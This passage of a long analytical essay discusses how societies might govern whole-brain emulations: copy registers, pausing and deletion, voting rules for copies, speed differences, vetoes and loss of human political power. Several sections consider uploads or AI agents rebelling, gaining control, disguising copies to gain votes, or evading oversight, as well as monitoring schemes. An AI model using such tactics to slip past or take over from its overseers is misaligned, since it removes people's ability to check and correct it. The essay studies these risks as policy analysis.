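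Tax officials and data center inspectors could keep the register up to date, but an operator might run two copies under one entry, each working half the day, or run one registered copy ten times as fast to get ten workers' output. A useful register would have to record computing time as well as names. Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the exchange between Hanson and Hughes, proposed software locks developed from those that protect digital media, but expected crackers to get around them.

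Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, which would remove one reason to make them but would also punish the copies for something their maker did. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions holding a whole clan of copies responsible for what any one of them does, preferably through fines that the clan could insure against. Each clan would then have a reason to report its own hidden members. This approach wouldn't work as well on a superorganism, whose members don't fear personal punishment. Bostrom and Shulman think penalties for such a group might have to target its goals or whoever created it.

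### Pausing and deletion

Biological humans might want the power to pause a dangerous upload, and every upload would want protection against being paused by an enemy. A law could let operators pause an upload only with its consent or a judge's order, except for a short time in an emergency. The law could also require that an upload consent shortly before being deleted, so that a clause signed years earlier would not be enough.

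Operators could get around a ban on deletion by pausing uploads indefinitely. They could also raise the rent until an upload ran out of money, then say the upload had ended under the terms it accepted when it was made. The law would need to limit how long pauses can last, set up a public fund to run uploads who couldn't pay, and limit copying to keep the fund solvent.

Sandberg points out that an upload restored from backup suffers only a "partial" death, losing the memories it has formed since the backup. A court might reasonably treat the loss of an afternoon differently from the loss of ten years. Editing an upload is a harder problem because the edited version may sincerely approve of the change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state observe the effects and decide whether to veto them. This safeguard would work only if the operator could not choose which saved state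 to consult, since it could pick one that was likely to approve.

### When one country refuses

Near the end of the exchange, Hanson said that wage laws would fail if any country became a "free wage zone", so they would require global governance. Hughes replied, "Here we agree." Hanson had argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a national ban would only delay uploading until another country developed it.

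Even a small country could undermine a treaty if uploads made its economy grow fast enough. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world economy and doubles its output every month, while other countries double theirs once a year. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in just over seven months. If its economy doubled once a year and the others grew by 3 percent a year, overtaking them would take about seven years, which is probably long enough for negotiations or sanctions.

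Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow would be more likely than an immediate war, because an attacker would lose a lot against an equal but little against a far weaker opponent. They expect access to space to matter greatly, since most of the solar system's resources are there and existing property arrangements don't cover them. Superorganisms spread across several countries could also survive a crackdown by any one country.

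The other countries would have some power over a holdout. If each upload needed 20,000 chips, they could refuse to sell chips to the holdout, which would then have to build its own factories before its upload population could explode. They could also refuse to buy its uploads' services. These measures would become less effective as each upload needed fewer chips and the holdout needed less trade.

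A permissive government would have its own reason to sign a treaty, because its citizens, and perhaps its ministers, would be the first to lose control to the uploads. But a ruler who expected to command those uploads might accept that risk. The treaty would also need inspectors whom both sides trusted, perhaps joint teams of copies, as in Shulman's proposal.

In his closing remarks, Hughes discussed Bostrom's idea of a singleton. He thought a global authority that guided competition was more attractive than banning useful technologies, but doubted that most people would want to live under a despot or a superintelligent AI. He wanted the authority to be accountable and replaceable, but a government strong enough to police every computer on Earth would be harder to replace.

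### Whether delay makes matters worse

Hughes's last safeguard is time, but if Hanson's 1994 argument is right, delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Hanson's claim about inequality assumes that the first uploads gain a lasting advantage from experience, because scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing upload or because hardware is cheap enough for the first uploads to run very fast.

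The cost estimates in the first section can be used to test his claim about suddenness. If scientists had a working brain model now and computing costs halved every two years, legislators would have 21 years to watch uploads at work before a 20,000-chip upload cost no more than a $40 hourly wage. If a ban delayed the model by ten years, they would have 11. If it delayed the model by 31 years, the first upload would cost about $1.25 an hour, and employers would want as many as the supply of chips allowed.

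Hanson is right that delaying uploading would make its arrival more sudden, if everything else continues as before. He noted that delay can have the opposite effect on other technologies. Postponing machines that build things atom by atom, for example, would probably make their arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. Delaying uploading would make its arrival less sudden too if governments also slowed the improvement of computers, but AI companies and their customers would have strong reasons to resist that.

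The part about inequality is weaker. Scanning would probably get cheaper during a delay, and laboratories could use the time to scan thousands of people instead of a few dozen. But employers might still choose the same few hundred workers from this larger group, so more scans would not guarantee a more equal result. The delay might also make families wait decades for their relatives' uploads to be run, since the scan is fatal and most volunteers would presumably be near death.

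A government could also avoid a sudden change by lifting its ban gradually. If it allowed 1,000 uploads in the first year and doubled the limit every year, there would be a billion after 20 years, however cheap computers had become. Hanson's argument is much stronger against a ban that suddenly collapses than against a limit like this. But as hardware got cheaper, hidden copies would become more profitable, and the limit would be harder to enforce. A government that couldn't find John Smith's 10,000 copies in the first year would have little chance of controlling the number in the twentieth.

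## The view that rule by uploads is still human rule, and whether biological humans should rule them

If a government cannot limit the number of uploads, most of its residents, and eventually most of its ministers, may be uploads. People who use "human" in the broad sense, which includes uploads, would not call this a loss of human control. Members of an upload parliament would have human motives and loyalties, and could remember growing up in families and being hungry. The Scientific American essay describes an upload as, in a sense, "you". It also describes Hanson's *The Age of Em* as optimistic about uploads replacing biological humans, because Hanson expects uploads to be smarter, more rational and generally more successful.

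Suppose a city's mayor is dying, and the residents agree that her upload can finish her term. The upload loves the mayor's daughter, remembers the mayor's promises and loses its temper with the same colleagues. Residents might notice less change than if they had elected her opponent.

### Human motives do not guarantee shared interests

Human motives aren't enough to make people look after one another, which is why people need courts and locks. Dictators and burglars have human motives too. Most people care a great deal about themselves and their families, somewhat less about their neighbors, and not very much about strangers. An upload with perfectly human motives would do the same, and before long most of its neighbors might be uploads, so it might care more about other uploads than about biological humans.

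Its interests could also change while its values stayed the same. The mayor may have opposed building data centers on farmland because she thought a city should provide for its residents' basic needs. Her upload can still believe this, but it needs electricity rather than food, and so do most of the people it now meets. Her daughter's need for food might keep it from favoring data centers over farmland for a while, but an upload whose family had all uploaded or died would not have that reason to hold back.

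Uploads might neglect biological humans without being selfish. Public health services already refuse some treatments because the same money would give other patients more years of life, and an upload health minister could keep that rule, which biological humans wrote. At $6 an hour, an upload costs about $53,000 a year to run, so the rule would favor a biological human who can live on $20,000 a year. If the cost of an upload fell to $2,000 a year, the rule would favor uploads, because the money that keeps one biological human alive would keep ten uploads running.

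Uploads would have as much reason to fear one another as biological humans would have to fear them. Courts can restrain corrupt officials today partly because those officials cannot think faster than judges or copy themselves 10,000 times. A corrupt upload might be able to do both, so "rule by uploads" could mean that one person's copies ruled everyone else, including the other uploads.

### Whether the upload is the same person, and whether it feels anything

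Offices, property and promises belong to particular people, so it matters whether an upload is the same person as the original. If a mayor's upload is a new person with her memories, nobody elected it. If the upload is the mayor, a second copy has an equally good claim to the office, and the two may soon disagree about the budget. A city could avoid the problem by ending an official's term when they are scanned and holding a new election.

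These doubts matter less to the broader claim that humans would still be governing. Even if an upload of the mayor is not the same person as she is, it can still love her daughter and share her idea of a fair tax. It could therefore be human in most of the ways voters care about, even if it did not inherit her office.

The possibility that an upload feels nothing is harder to set aside. The Scientific American essay gives some reason to expect uploads to be conscious, since on some theories consciousness arises from interactions between parts of the brain, and a computer could reproduce those. But the science is unsettled, and uploads might also have different emotions from ours, possibly worse ones. Asking them would not help much, because a faithful model of a person would presumably answer as the person would, whether or not it felt anything.

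In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider how much confidence a decision would need, using the example of Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the scans of thousands of people and then training the result. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's. They compare her to a coma patient who is probably conscious, and say it would be wrong to put the patient in a state that would hurt if the patient could feel it.

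An upload of one person should presumably get at least as much benefit of the doubt as an averaged upload, because it more closely resembles a working human brain. Even a 1 percent chance that uploads are conscious is serious in a city with 9 million of them. They would all run on similar hardware, so either nearly all of them would be conscious or nearly none would. If the city denied them rights, it would be taking a 1 percent chance of wronging about 9 million people.

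### The case for leaving biological humans in charge

One argument for rule by biological humans is that they were there first. They built the institutions that uploads would inherit, and many would never have agreed to share them with an unlimited number of copies. This argument counts more against copies that employers make to order than against people who move from a body to a computer. A woman born in 1960 who uploads has been part of society as long as her twin sister who doesn't, and longer than any biological child born after the scan. The argument also gets weaker with each generation, since no biological child consents to the society it is born into.

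Biological humans would also find it harder to leave than uploads would. An upload could cross a continent in hours if both hosts cooperate, and could live in orbit without air or food. A biological human who dislikes the new government may have nowhere to go, and could join the uploads only through a scan that destroys the brain. This is a good reason to give biological humans some power over the air, water and farmland they need, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whom uploads may marry or how fast their minds may run.

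Biological humans may eventually cost far more to support than uploads, and an upload majority that needs no food or housing might resent paying for them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already think it right to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. This comparison gives some hope that biological humans would survive, but none of these minorities governs. The royal family kept its palaces but gave up nearly all its power, and Hanson similarly expects biological humans to keep their wealth but lose control.

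The argument from consciousness is stronger because one of the possible mistakes would be permanent. If biological humans stayed in charge and later learned that uploads were conscious, they could free the uploads and share power with them, though this would not help any they had already deleted. If unconscious uploads replaced biological humans, the most beautiful aspect of humanity could be lost forever, according to the Scientific American essay, and no conscious being would be left to regret it.

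However, that loss would come from extinction, and a biological population can lose every election and still survive. The danger is therefore a better argument for guaranteeing that population's survival than for letting it rule. But a majority of uploads could repeal an ordinary law that guaranteed its survival, so biological humans might need a veto over changes to that law, even if they had no other special power.

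Uploads might have their own reason to respect such a guarantee. The Scientific American essay suggests that they could think fast enough to solve problems such as global warming, but that a few large bombs might kill them all if they lived in a few giant cities. Biological humans spread over the countryside could survive to rebuild.

### Who should have a say in the law

In political philosophy, the boundary problem is the question of who should take part in which democratic decisions. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) collects eleven papers on it. Many discuss the all-subjected principle, that everyone subject to a law should have a vote in making it. The main alternative is the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

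In one of the papers, Vuko Andrić defends the all-subjected principle from the meaning of democracy. Democracy is self-government, and a group governs itself only if the rulers and the ruled are the same individuals. If A is the group that makes the laws and B is the group that must obey them, then for every individual i:

i ∈ A ↔ i ∈ B

In a city where only the 1 million biological humans can vote, the 9 million uploads are governed but have no part in governing, so the city is not a democracy. Andrić accepts that someone could agree and still prefer another form of government. Supporters of biological rule would then have to defend it as something other than democracy.

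David Miller thinks the principle is only part of the answer, but he gives a more practical reason for it. People subject to a government risk domination, and a vote protects them partly, though never completely. Uploads would need that protection more than most people, since a bad law could let an operator pause or delete them.

It is surprisingly hard to say who is subject to a law. Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, who criticize the principle that those subject to a law should have a vote on it, use the example of the American conscription law of 1917, which required men aged 21 to 30 to register. If only those men were subject to the law, then only they should have voted on it. But if the law required everyone in the world to register if they were male, lived in America and were the right age, then everyone was subject to it and should have had a vote, including a farmer in Peru.

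A law against unlicensed copying raises the same problem. If only uploads are subject to it, biological humans would have no vote on the law that determines how soon they become a small minority. Goodin and Arrhenius describe a middle reading, in which a law applies only to the country's residents but all of them count as subject to it. Uploads and biological humans would then both vote on copying. This result is sensible, but Goodin and Arrhenius object that the reading assumes from the start that existing borders are the right ones.

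They also mention apartheid South Africa, where only people who were not black could vote on laws that applied exclusively to black South Africans. A city that let only biological humans vote on deleting uploads would do something similar.

### What an upload would need to qualify

Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask what any entity, including an AI system, would need to qualify for the right to vote. Under the all-subjected principle, it would need to be a legal person. On a stricter version, it would also need to be able to follow the law and judge whether the government's authority is legitimate. Under the all-affected principle, they think the most plausible requirement is a capacity for conscious experience.

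A faithful upload could follow laws and judge governments because the original person could. Whether it counted as a legal person would depend on the legislature. Countries have made rivers legal persons, so little would stop them from doing the same for uploads. But a parliament of biological humans could refuse, then argue that uploads don't qualify for a vote because they aren't legal persons. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg acknowledge that requiring legal personhood makes membership depend on accidental features of a legal system. That is a serious weakness when the people who control the legal system want to keep others out.

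An unconscious upload might therefore deserve a vote under the all-subjected principle but not under its rival. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg suggest that the all-subjected principle may need to require consciousness too, because its defenders want to protect people's freedom, and a being with no experiences may have no freedom to protect. If they are right, a government would still have to consider whether uploads are conscious, even if they obey the law.

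### Caste, slavery and revolt

Democracies already deny the vote to some people who have to obey their laws, most obviously children. Children gain the vote when they grow up, but an upload excluded for having no body would stay excluded however long it ran. Permanent exclusion would resemble a caste system, and if uploads also could not own property or leave their employers, it would resemble slavery.

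Bradley and Saad list disenfranchisement among ten ways Emma's makers would plausibly wrong her. Rational agents with abilities like hers have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them. A welfare officer who defended Emma's interests inside the company would help but would not be enough, because outside laws, markets and governments also shape her life.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would be akin to racial supremacy. They allow that some digital minds might be so unlike humans that people would owe them different duties, but say this excuse does not cover whole brain emulations. They also propose that if two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, neither the material they run on nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. These two principles would protect a conscious upload, but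 they don't help anyone tell whether it is conscious.

Uploads might rebel before philosophers settle whether biological humans should rule them. At ten times human speed, they would experience a ten-year wait for reform as a century, and they could stop running the power grid. Hanson's advice to integrate uploads rests partly on this kind of danger. But the danger is a reason for caution and doesn't give uploads a moral claim to the vote. A frightened government might restart the rebels from old saved states instead of letting them vote.

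Biological voters might vote to end their monopoly on power before any revolt. Suppose 300,000 of the city's 1 million biological humans plan to upload before they die, and another 250,000 have a parent or partner who has already uploaded. If they all voted for upload rights, they would win with 55 percent of the vote.

Equal votes would not necessarily produce equal influence. Miller argues that political equality fails when the same majority wins every time, and that this can justify drawing new boundaries around groups who could govern themselves as equals. Biological humans who lost every vote about food and land to uploads would have a good case for their own territory, but they would have difficulty finding one whose water and electricity did not depend on neighboring uploads.

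### Competing claims to resources

Whoever governs also decides who gets scarce land and electricity. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the same energy could sustain far more life for digital minds than for biological humans, there would be a powerful argument for favoring the digital minds in a shortage. A simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

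Many ethical views reject that conclusion because they don't require people to give away everything they own, and they forbid others to take it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that ordinary democratic commitments would still cause trouble. If everyone has an equal vote and may reproduce freely, the fastest-growing group will eventually control welfare payments and property law.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper seems to confuse the claims of individuals and groups. The 2020 paper defines "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who turn resources into well-being better than any human can, but its first reason for expecting them is that digital minds could become very numerous. The objection matters because many people think one large need should come before any number of small ones. Still, some of the 2020 paper's other reasons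 concern individuals. For example, a single upload could use more hardware to run faster, and so live through many more years than a biological human in the same century.

The ability to pause uploads is sometimes a reason to give biological humans priority. If electricity runs short for two months, an operator can pause an upload and restart it afterward, and the upload loses only time. A biological human who goes without food for two months will probably die. In a temporary emergency it would therefore make sense to feed biological humans first, even if that costs more. This argument is weaker in a permanent shortage, because a paused upload might never be restarted.

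Shulman and Bostrom consider several defenses of privileging humans. One is that a community may favor its own members, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But digital minds who worked as administrators or assistants would belong to the community too, and the mayor's daughter would be closer to her mother's upload than to most biological humans. Another defense is that a stronger party can fairly bargain for a larger share. That would help biological humans only while they were the stronger party, and uploads could use the same argument once they were stronger.

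Shulman and Bostrom also propose a better test, which is whether people would accept a rule if it applied to biological humans in a similar situation. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit births, so a limit on copying passes the test. A law that takes away someone's vote because she moved to a computer does much worse, since few people would accept a law that disenfranchised everyone with an artificial heart. The test therefore supports restricting what uploads can do with copies, including how many votes they get, but gives little support to ruling over uploads who have made none.

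### Creating only minds that do not want freedom

Biological humans might avoid much of this conflict by refusing to create digital minds that want to govern themselves. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its makers design it to want above all to plunge into the Sun and report what it finds, and it does so joyfully. Bradley and Saad think making such a mind is ethically dubious, partly because it may never have the chance to reflect on its values and change them.

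Shulman and Bostrom are more open to designing minds that support human privileges, and they give two reasons why this might be less objectionable than genetically engineering an obedient child. A new mind may have no natural default preferences, so programmers have to give it some. They might also be able to build a mind with no hidden wishes that its support for human privileges would suppress.

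Neither reason applies well to an upload. It has an obvious default, the person as she was when scanned. It also has that person's other wishes, formed over a lifetime, so an engineer who removed her desire for independence might leave her missing her friends and resenting her employer without knowing why. The more the engineer changed, the weaker the claim would be that a human was still governing, or even that the human still existed.

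An employer could instead look for volunteers who already cared little about independence, as Caplan expects, though their views might change after the scan. A volunteer could also agree in advance to have her desire for freedom removed. Bradley and Saad argue that consent to serious harm requires much stronger evidence when the procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger. They add that a mind may stop consenting if it changes drastically. A dying volunteer with no other way to survive would find it hard to refuse.

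The choice with uploads is mostly whether to make them at all. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would override humans' own. The Scientific American essay considers holding back the research that uploading depends on, but notes that brain science also advances medicine and that imaging technology helps monitor pollution and find landmines. It concludes that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks.

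A government could allow that research and ban only the running of a complete human brain model. This would prevent the conflict without forcing any upload to live under biological rule. The ban's main opponents would probably be dying patients who wanted to upload, and they would be biological humans with votes.

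## How votes would be counted when voters can be copied

If those patients won and their uploads kept the vote, election officials would have to decide whether each copy gets its own vote. Suppose a town has 1,000 biological voters and ten uploads, each running as 1,000 copies. If every running copy has a vote, uploads cast 10,000 of the 11,000 votes, or 91 percent. If each original person has one vote, regardless of the number of copies, uploads cast ten of 1,010 votes, or 1 percent.

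Elections that give each person one vote have relied on new voters being slow and expensive to add, as a commenter points out in *ideal governance for companies countries and more*, an online discussion. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

### A vote for every copy

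The simplest rule would let every upload running on election day vote. A copy that has spent ten years apart from its original, with its own job and friends, has probably become a separate person, and this rule would treat it as one. But the rule would also make elections very cheap to buy. If running a copy costs $6 an hour, a clan could start 1,000 copies on election morning, have them vote, and delete them an hour later for $6,000.

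Slow copies might be cheaper still. Hanson estimates that an upload's cost falls in proportion to its speed, down to a millionth of human speed or less, so 1,000 copies running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as one running at human speed. He thinks one vote per upload would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. The 1,000 slow copies would then share one vote. But if the town's 10,000 copies ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 10 million votes against the biological humans' 1,000. In *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 online discussion of democracy among uploads started by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one participant noted that this rule gives more power to the rich if uploads can buy speed.

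Officials could refuse the vote to copies that exist only for a day. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give this some support in *Artificial Persons*, where they argue that personhood rests on abilities exercised over a whole life and therefore doubt that an AI system lasting a few minutes could qualify. An election-day copy is a harder case because it remembers decades of life and would have gone on living if its clan had let it.

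Another possibility is to give every copy a vote but put each clan in a single constituency. *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) suggests that representation need not follow geography, and could follow age or birthdays. Copies share their original's birthday, so if the town elected one representative for each day of the year, the ten clans could win at most ten of 365 seats. The two or three biological humans born on the same day as a clan's original would have no real say in who represented them. But clans with 183 different birthdays could win a majority of seats with only a handful of copies each.

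### One vote for each original person

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if biological humans could duplicate themselves, societies would stop the rich from winning elections by making "voting-clones". One way would be to require people to share their vote with their copies. In a town of a thousand uploads copied from one person, each would then cast a thousandth of a vote.

Suppose ten copies of a person share one vote equally, and one of them makes 990 more copies. If the law then divides the vote equally among all 1,000, the combined share of that copy and her new copies rises from 10 percent to 99 percent. A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed dividing only the copier's own share, which would keep their combined share at 10 percent. Either rule needs an exception for copies made without consent, because otherwise a thief could weaken an opponent's vote by copying her.

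To gain votes under this rule, a clan would need more originals, which *Replication Ethics* (2017) predicts would cost more than extra copies. But a rich clan could pay to revive cryonics patients who had never lived in the town. It could also blend several scans into a mind with no single original, then claim a new vote for it.

The rule wouldn't stop biological humans from losing their majority if enough of them uploaded. Once 496 of the 1,000 biological voters had uploaded, uploads would hold 506 of the 1,010 votes.

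The main objection in principle is that a copy with its own life and opinions would have a thousandth of its biological neighbor's voting power. Uploads might also still revolt. Armstrong lists stability among the features people hope for in a democracy, meaning that powerful groups can usually take power through the system instead of overthrowing it. With 1 percent of the votes, 10,000 uploads couldn't take power through the system.

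### Less weight for voters who resemble one another

The town could also reduce the weight of similar voters, on the theory that the thousandth copy adds little that the first hasn't already expressed. A formula from statistics shows how this might work. If a group has n voters, and their average similarity s runs from 0 for voters with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

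A clan of 1,000 copies with a similarity of 0.9 would have about 1.1 votes. The clan could cheat by randomly changing its members' hobbies, favorite colors, and other traits that don't matter politically. If this reduced their measured similarity to 0.1, the clan would have 9.9 votes.

Biological neighbors resemble one another too. If their average similarity were only 0.01, the town's 1,000 biological voters would count as 91. Assuming the clans don't resemble one another, the town would outvote ten honest clans, which would have 11 votes in total, but lose to ten disguised clans, which would have 99. The result depends almost entirely on how officials measure similarity, and measuring it would require them to examine voters' minds. The rule would also give people less voting weight for agreeing with one another, so a close religious village would count for less than the same number of hermits.

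A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested building a representative out of citizens' memories. Anyone could contribute experiences such as losing a child or living in poverty, and the builders would merge duplicates, so copying would add almost nothing to a voter's influence. But this would give power to the builders, who would decide which memories counted as duplicates and how each memory should affect the result.

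### One chamber for persons and one for bodies

Hughes told Hanson that liberal democracy rests on a "consensual myth" of separate, continuous individuals. His legislature would have two houses, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. In the town, biological humans would hold 99 percent of the votes for the house of personalities. If each running copy counted as a body, uploads would hold 91 percent of the votes for the house of bodies. A bill would have to pass both houses, so each group could block the other's bills.

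Who controlled each house would depend on the wording. If "bodies" meant only living ones, biological humans would control both houses. But uploads could claim that copies who had lived apart for years had become different personalities. Hanson thinks copies would diverge quickly, and Hughes agreed, except where they stayed networked closely enough to share one consciousness. If a court accepted the uploads' claim, they would gradually gain control of the house of personalities.

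Two opposed houses would also leave in place whatever arrangement existed when they first met. If the town had already turned half its farmland over to data centers, biological humans couldn't get it back. Brin liked Hughes's suggestion and imagined a legislature of many houses, but each additional house could give another group the power to block change.

### A waiting period or a fee

Copies could wait to vote, as children do. A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested a moderate delay, so that copies would have time to become different from their originals. With an 18-year wait, uploads in the town would have 1 percent of the vote until the wait ended and 91 percent the next day. The law would have to specify calendar years, because an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week. It would also have to exclude any time a copy spent saved but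 not running, or clans could store future voters for almost nothing.

Another participant replied that people could design uploads not to diverge, and that selection would favor such uploads. Delaying new copies' right to vote would at least stop clans from multiplying just before an election and merging afterward. Someone else proposed letting copies vote once they had absorbed the values of the rest of the population. But a hostile upload might learn to imitate a typical citizen, and a government that chose which values qualified would in effect decide the election.

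A fee would make votes expensive without imposing a waiting period. If each new voter cost $10,000, the ten original uploads would need to buy 991 more votes to outvote the biological humans, for about $9.9 million. That might be a good investment if the town's land were worth more. Companies already let people buy votes by buying shares, but shareholders can sell and leave more easily than a town's residents can. The fee would also exclude poor copies. A copy that earned $8 an hour and spent $6 of it on hardware would have to save the remaining $2 for 5,000 hours to pay the fee.

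### What speed does to institutions

Even a fair count would leave biological humans at a disadvantage if uploads ran much faster than they do. The size of the disadvantage would depend on whether uploads ran at a few times human speed or at 1,000 times, as in Hanson's scenario.

| Procedure | Clock time | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking a minister | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 7 days |
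| Emergency decree | 24 hours | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| Custody before a hearing | 7 days | 35 days | 19 years |
| Public debate | 30 days | 150 days | 82 years |
| Term of office | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |

If uploads ran at five times human speed, legislatures and courts could probably adapt. At 1,000 times, no single term of office would suit everyone. *Reimagining Democracy* asks whether ten days might be a better term for some posts and ten years for others. A ten-day term would feel like 27 years to these uploads, while biological humans would have to vote 36 times a year. An upload could pause between elections, but rivals who stayed active would experience decades in which to organize against it.

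Judges would have similar trouble with differences in speed. They could slow a defendant down so that a week in custody felt like a week, but the defendant's business would then fall 19 years behind its competitors. A five-year sentence would have to specify whether it meant calendar years or years as the defendant experienced them. If uploads ran the courts at full speed, they could hear a case and two appeals before a biological landowner had finished reading the first ruling.

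Emergencies would pose the greatest danger. Uploaded attackers could spend a subjective week changing their plans in the time it took to wake a biological minister, so upload officers would need authority to respond without her. If the law let them govern by decree for 24 hours, they would have almost three subjective years to make themselves hard to remove. Bostrom and Shulman, like Caplan, worry about how many upheavals would fit into one human lifetime. One revolution per subjective century would mean ten each calendar year. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and equally stable social and economic protections.

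### Speed limits and fast delegates

A government could require uploads in public office to run at human speed so that biological colleagues could keep up with them in conversation and reading. But an official could evade the limit by having a fast copy prepare everything overnight. In eight hours, at 1,000 times human speed, the copy would have 11 months to write a bill, anticipate objections and plan the next day's meeting. The limit would also be dangerous in a war against a country that didn't have one.

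Limiting how fast the town makes decisions would be easier than limiting how fast uploads think. The town could make every law wait 30 calendar days before taking effect, whoever wrote it. Biological humans would then have time to read it, though uploads who wrote it would still have had 82 subjective years to prepare their case.

Biological humans could also appoint delegates that think as fast as uploads. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins", language models that represent a particular voter's political preferences and can act as an assistant or go-between. The idea extends Hidalgo's 2018 proposal to use software agents so that people could take part in politics more often and in more detail. A fast enough twin could follow the whole 82-year debate and report to its voter every evening.

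The voter would have to rely on the twin's judgment about what to report. If it made 550 choices a day and matched what she would have wanted 95 percent of the time, it would get about 27 wrong. Random mistakes by 1,000 twins would partly cancel out, but twins from one company might all make the same mistake. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that nonexperts might rely on authorities who can verify that particular AI systems are honest, and be more confident when different systems agree. The town could require twins from several makers and ask voters to decide personally whenever the twins disagreed.

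Hanson proposes another way to trust someone who knows more. Two copies, one from each side, enter a sealed computer that he calls a safe. One explains everything to the other, and the safe releases only a single yes or no. A biological voter would have to undergo a fatal scan to send a copy of herself, but she could send a copy of her late mother's upload to study a bill for a subjective year. She would have her mother's opinion in under nine hours.

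An elected legislature might also need delegates who run as fast as the officials they supervise. *Rapid fire governance*, a blog post about AI in American government, proposes giving Congress its own AI agents, which could see all the work of the executive's agents. If Congress found unconstitutional behavior, it could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. Speed would matter because a month's delay might amount to years at the pace the agents work. This is a better check than reading reports afterward, but Congress would have to trust its own agents to recognize violations.

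### Whether a veto is control

Biological humans might keep final authority by vetoing uploads' decisions, but they would struggle to review laws as fast as uploads could pass them. An upload legislature that passed 200 laws per subjective year and ran at 1,000 times human speed would pass 200,000 per calendar year, or about 550 a day. Almost all of these would take effect unread if they became law unless vetoed, while requiring explicit approval would stall almost all of them, including laws needed to repair the water supply.

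A panel could instead read ten laws a day at random. Each law would have only a 1.8 percent chance of review, but if the legislature passed 100 harmful laws in a year, the panel would have an 84 percent chance of reading at least one. A large penalty might then deter the legislators, provided the panel could recognize a harmful law.

To control whether a proposal takes effect, a person needs a fair idea of what will happen if she refuses it, but she doesn't need to understand everything about it. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. If uploads had six weeks of subjective time to choose how to describe a danger, and then told a town at noon that its dam would fail by one o'clock without a new law, biological humans could veto the law only by risking a flood they had no way to assess.

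A veto also can't be used to propose anything or to reverse what has already happened. Uploads could pass a hundred small changes, each too minor to veto, that together made the town dependent on them. A veto therefore gives biological humans control mainly where refusing a change leaves them with something familiar that they can live on. A veto over farmland sales or changes to their own voting rights would meet this test better than one over chip design or monetary policy.

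Even a narrow veto would need an enforcer, perhaps loyal copies like those in Shulman's police force. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled side design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it, which makes hidden loyalties less likely. Biological humans could use this arrangement with uploads only if they could still design a capable enforcer.

### Majority, veto or voice

In the town, these schemes would give biological humans the following power.

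| Scheme | Biological share of votes | Power | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote per copy | 9% | A voice | More copies |
| Votes weighted by speed, with uploads at 1,000 times | 0.01% | Barely a voice | Faster hardware |
| A vote per original | 99% | A majority | Half the town uploading |
| Less weight for similar voters | 48% to 89% | Uncertain | Disguised copies |
| Two chambers | 99% in one, 9% in the other | A veto | Copies counting as new personalities |
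| An 18-year wait | 99%, then 9% | A majority, then a voice | The end of the wait |
| A $10,000 fee | 99% at first | A majority | $9.9 million |

The third column shows legal power, and large differences in thinking speed between uploads and biological humans would weaken all of it. A biological majority that could not follow what its government did between elections might control little more than who held office.

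Biological voters would probably choose the first scheme. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 30 percent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. Uploads might get more support than digital minds in general, because many voters would have known them before they were scanned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Giving every copy a vote could do this directly.

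Starting with one vote per original or with two chambers would be safer, because biological humans could later agree to give copies more votes but might not have enough votes to reverse that decision.

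## Whether people whose work is not needed keep political power

Biological humans could hold 99 percent of the votes in a town and still be ignored, because elections matter only while the officials who run the police, the treasury and the power grid act on the results. In an upload society, most of those officials would probably be uploads. Hanson expects biological humans to live on their capital and thinks they could keep their rights much as pensioners do. But governments may respect people's rights mainly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In that case, biological humans could lose their rights some time after uploads took their jobs.

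### What governments need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose political power if AI replaced their work. It argues that people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, but also because those institutions cannot function without them. Labor has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines did the work, less money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

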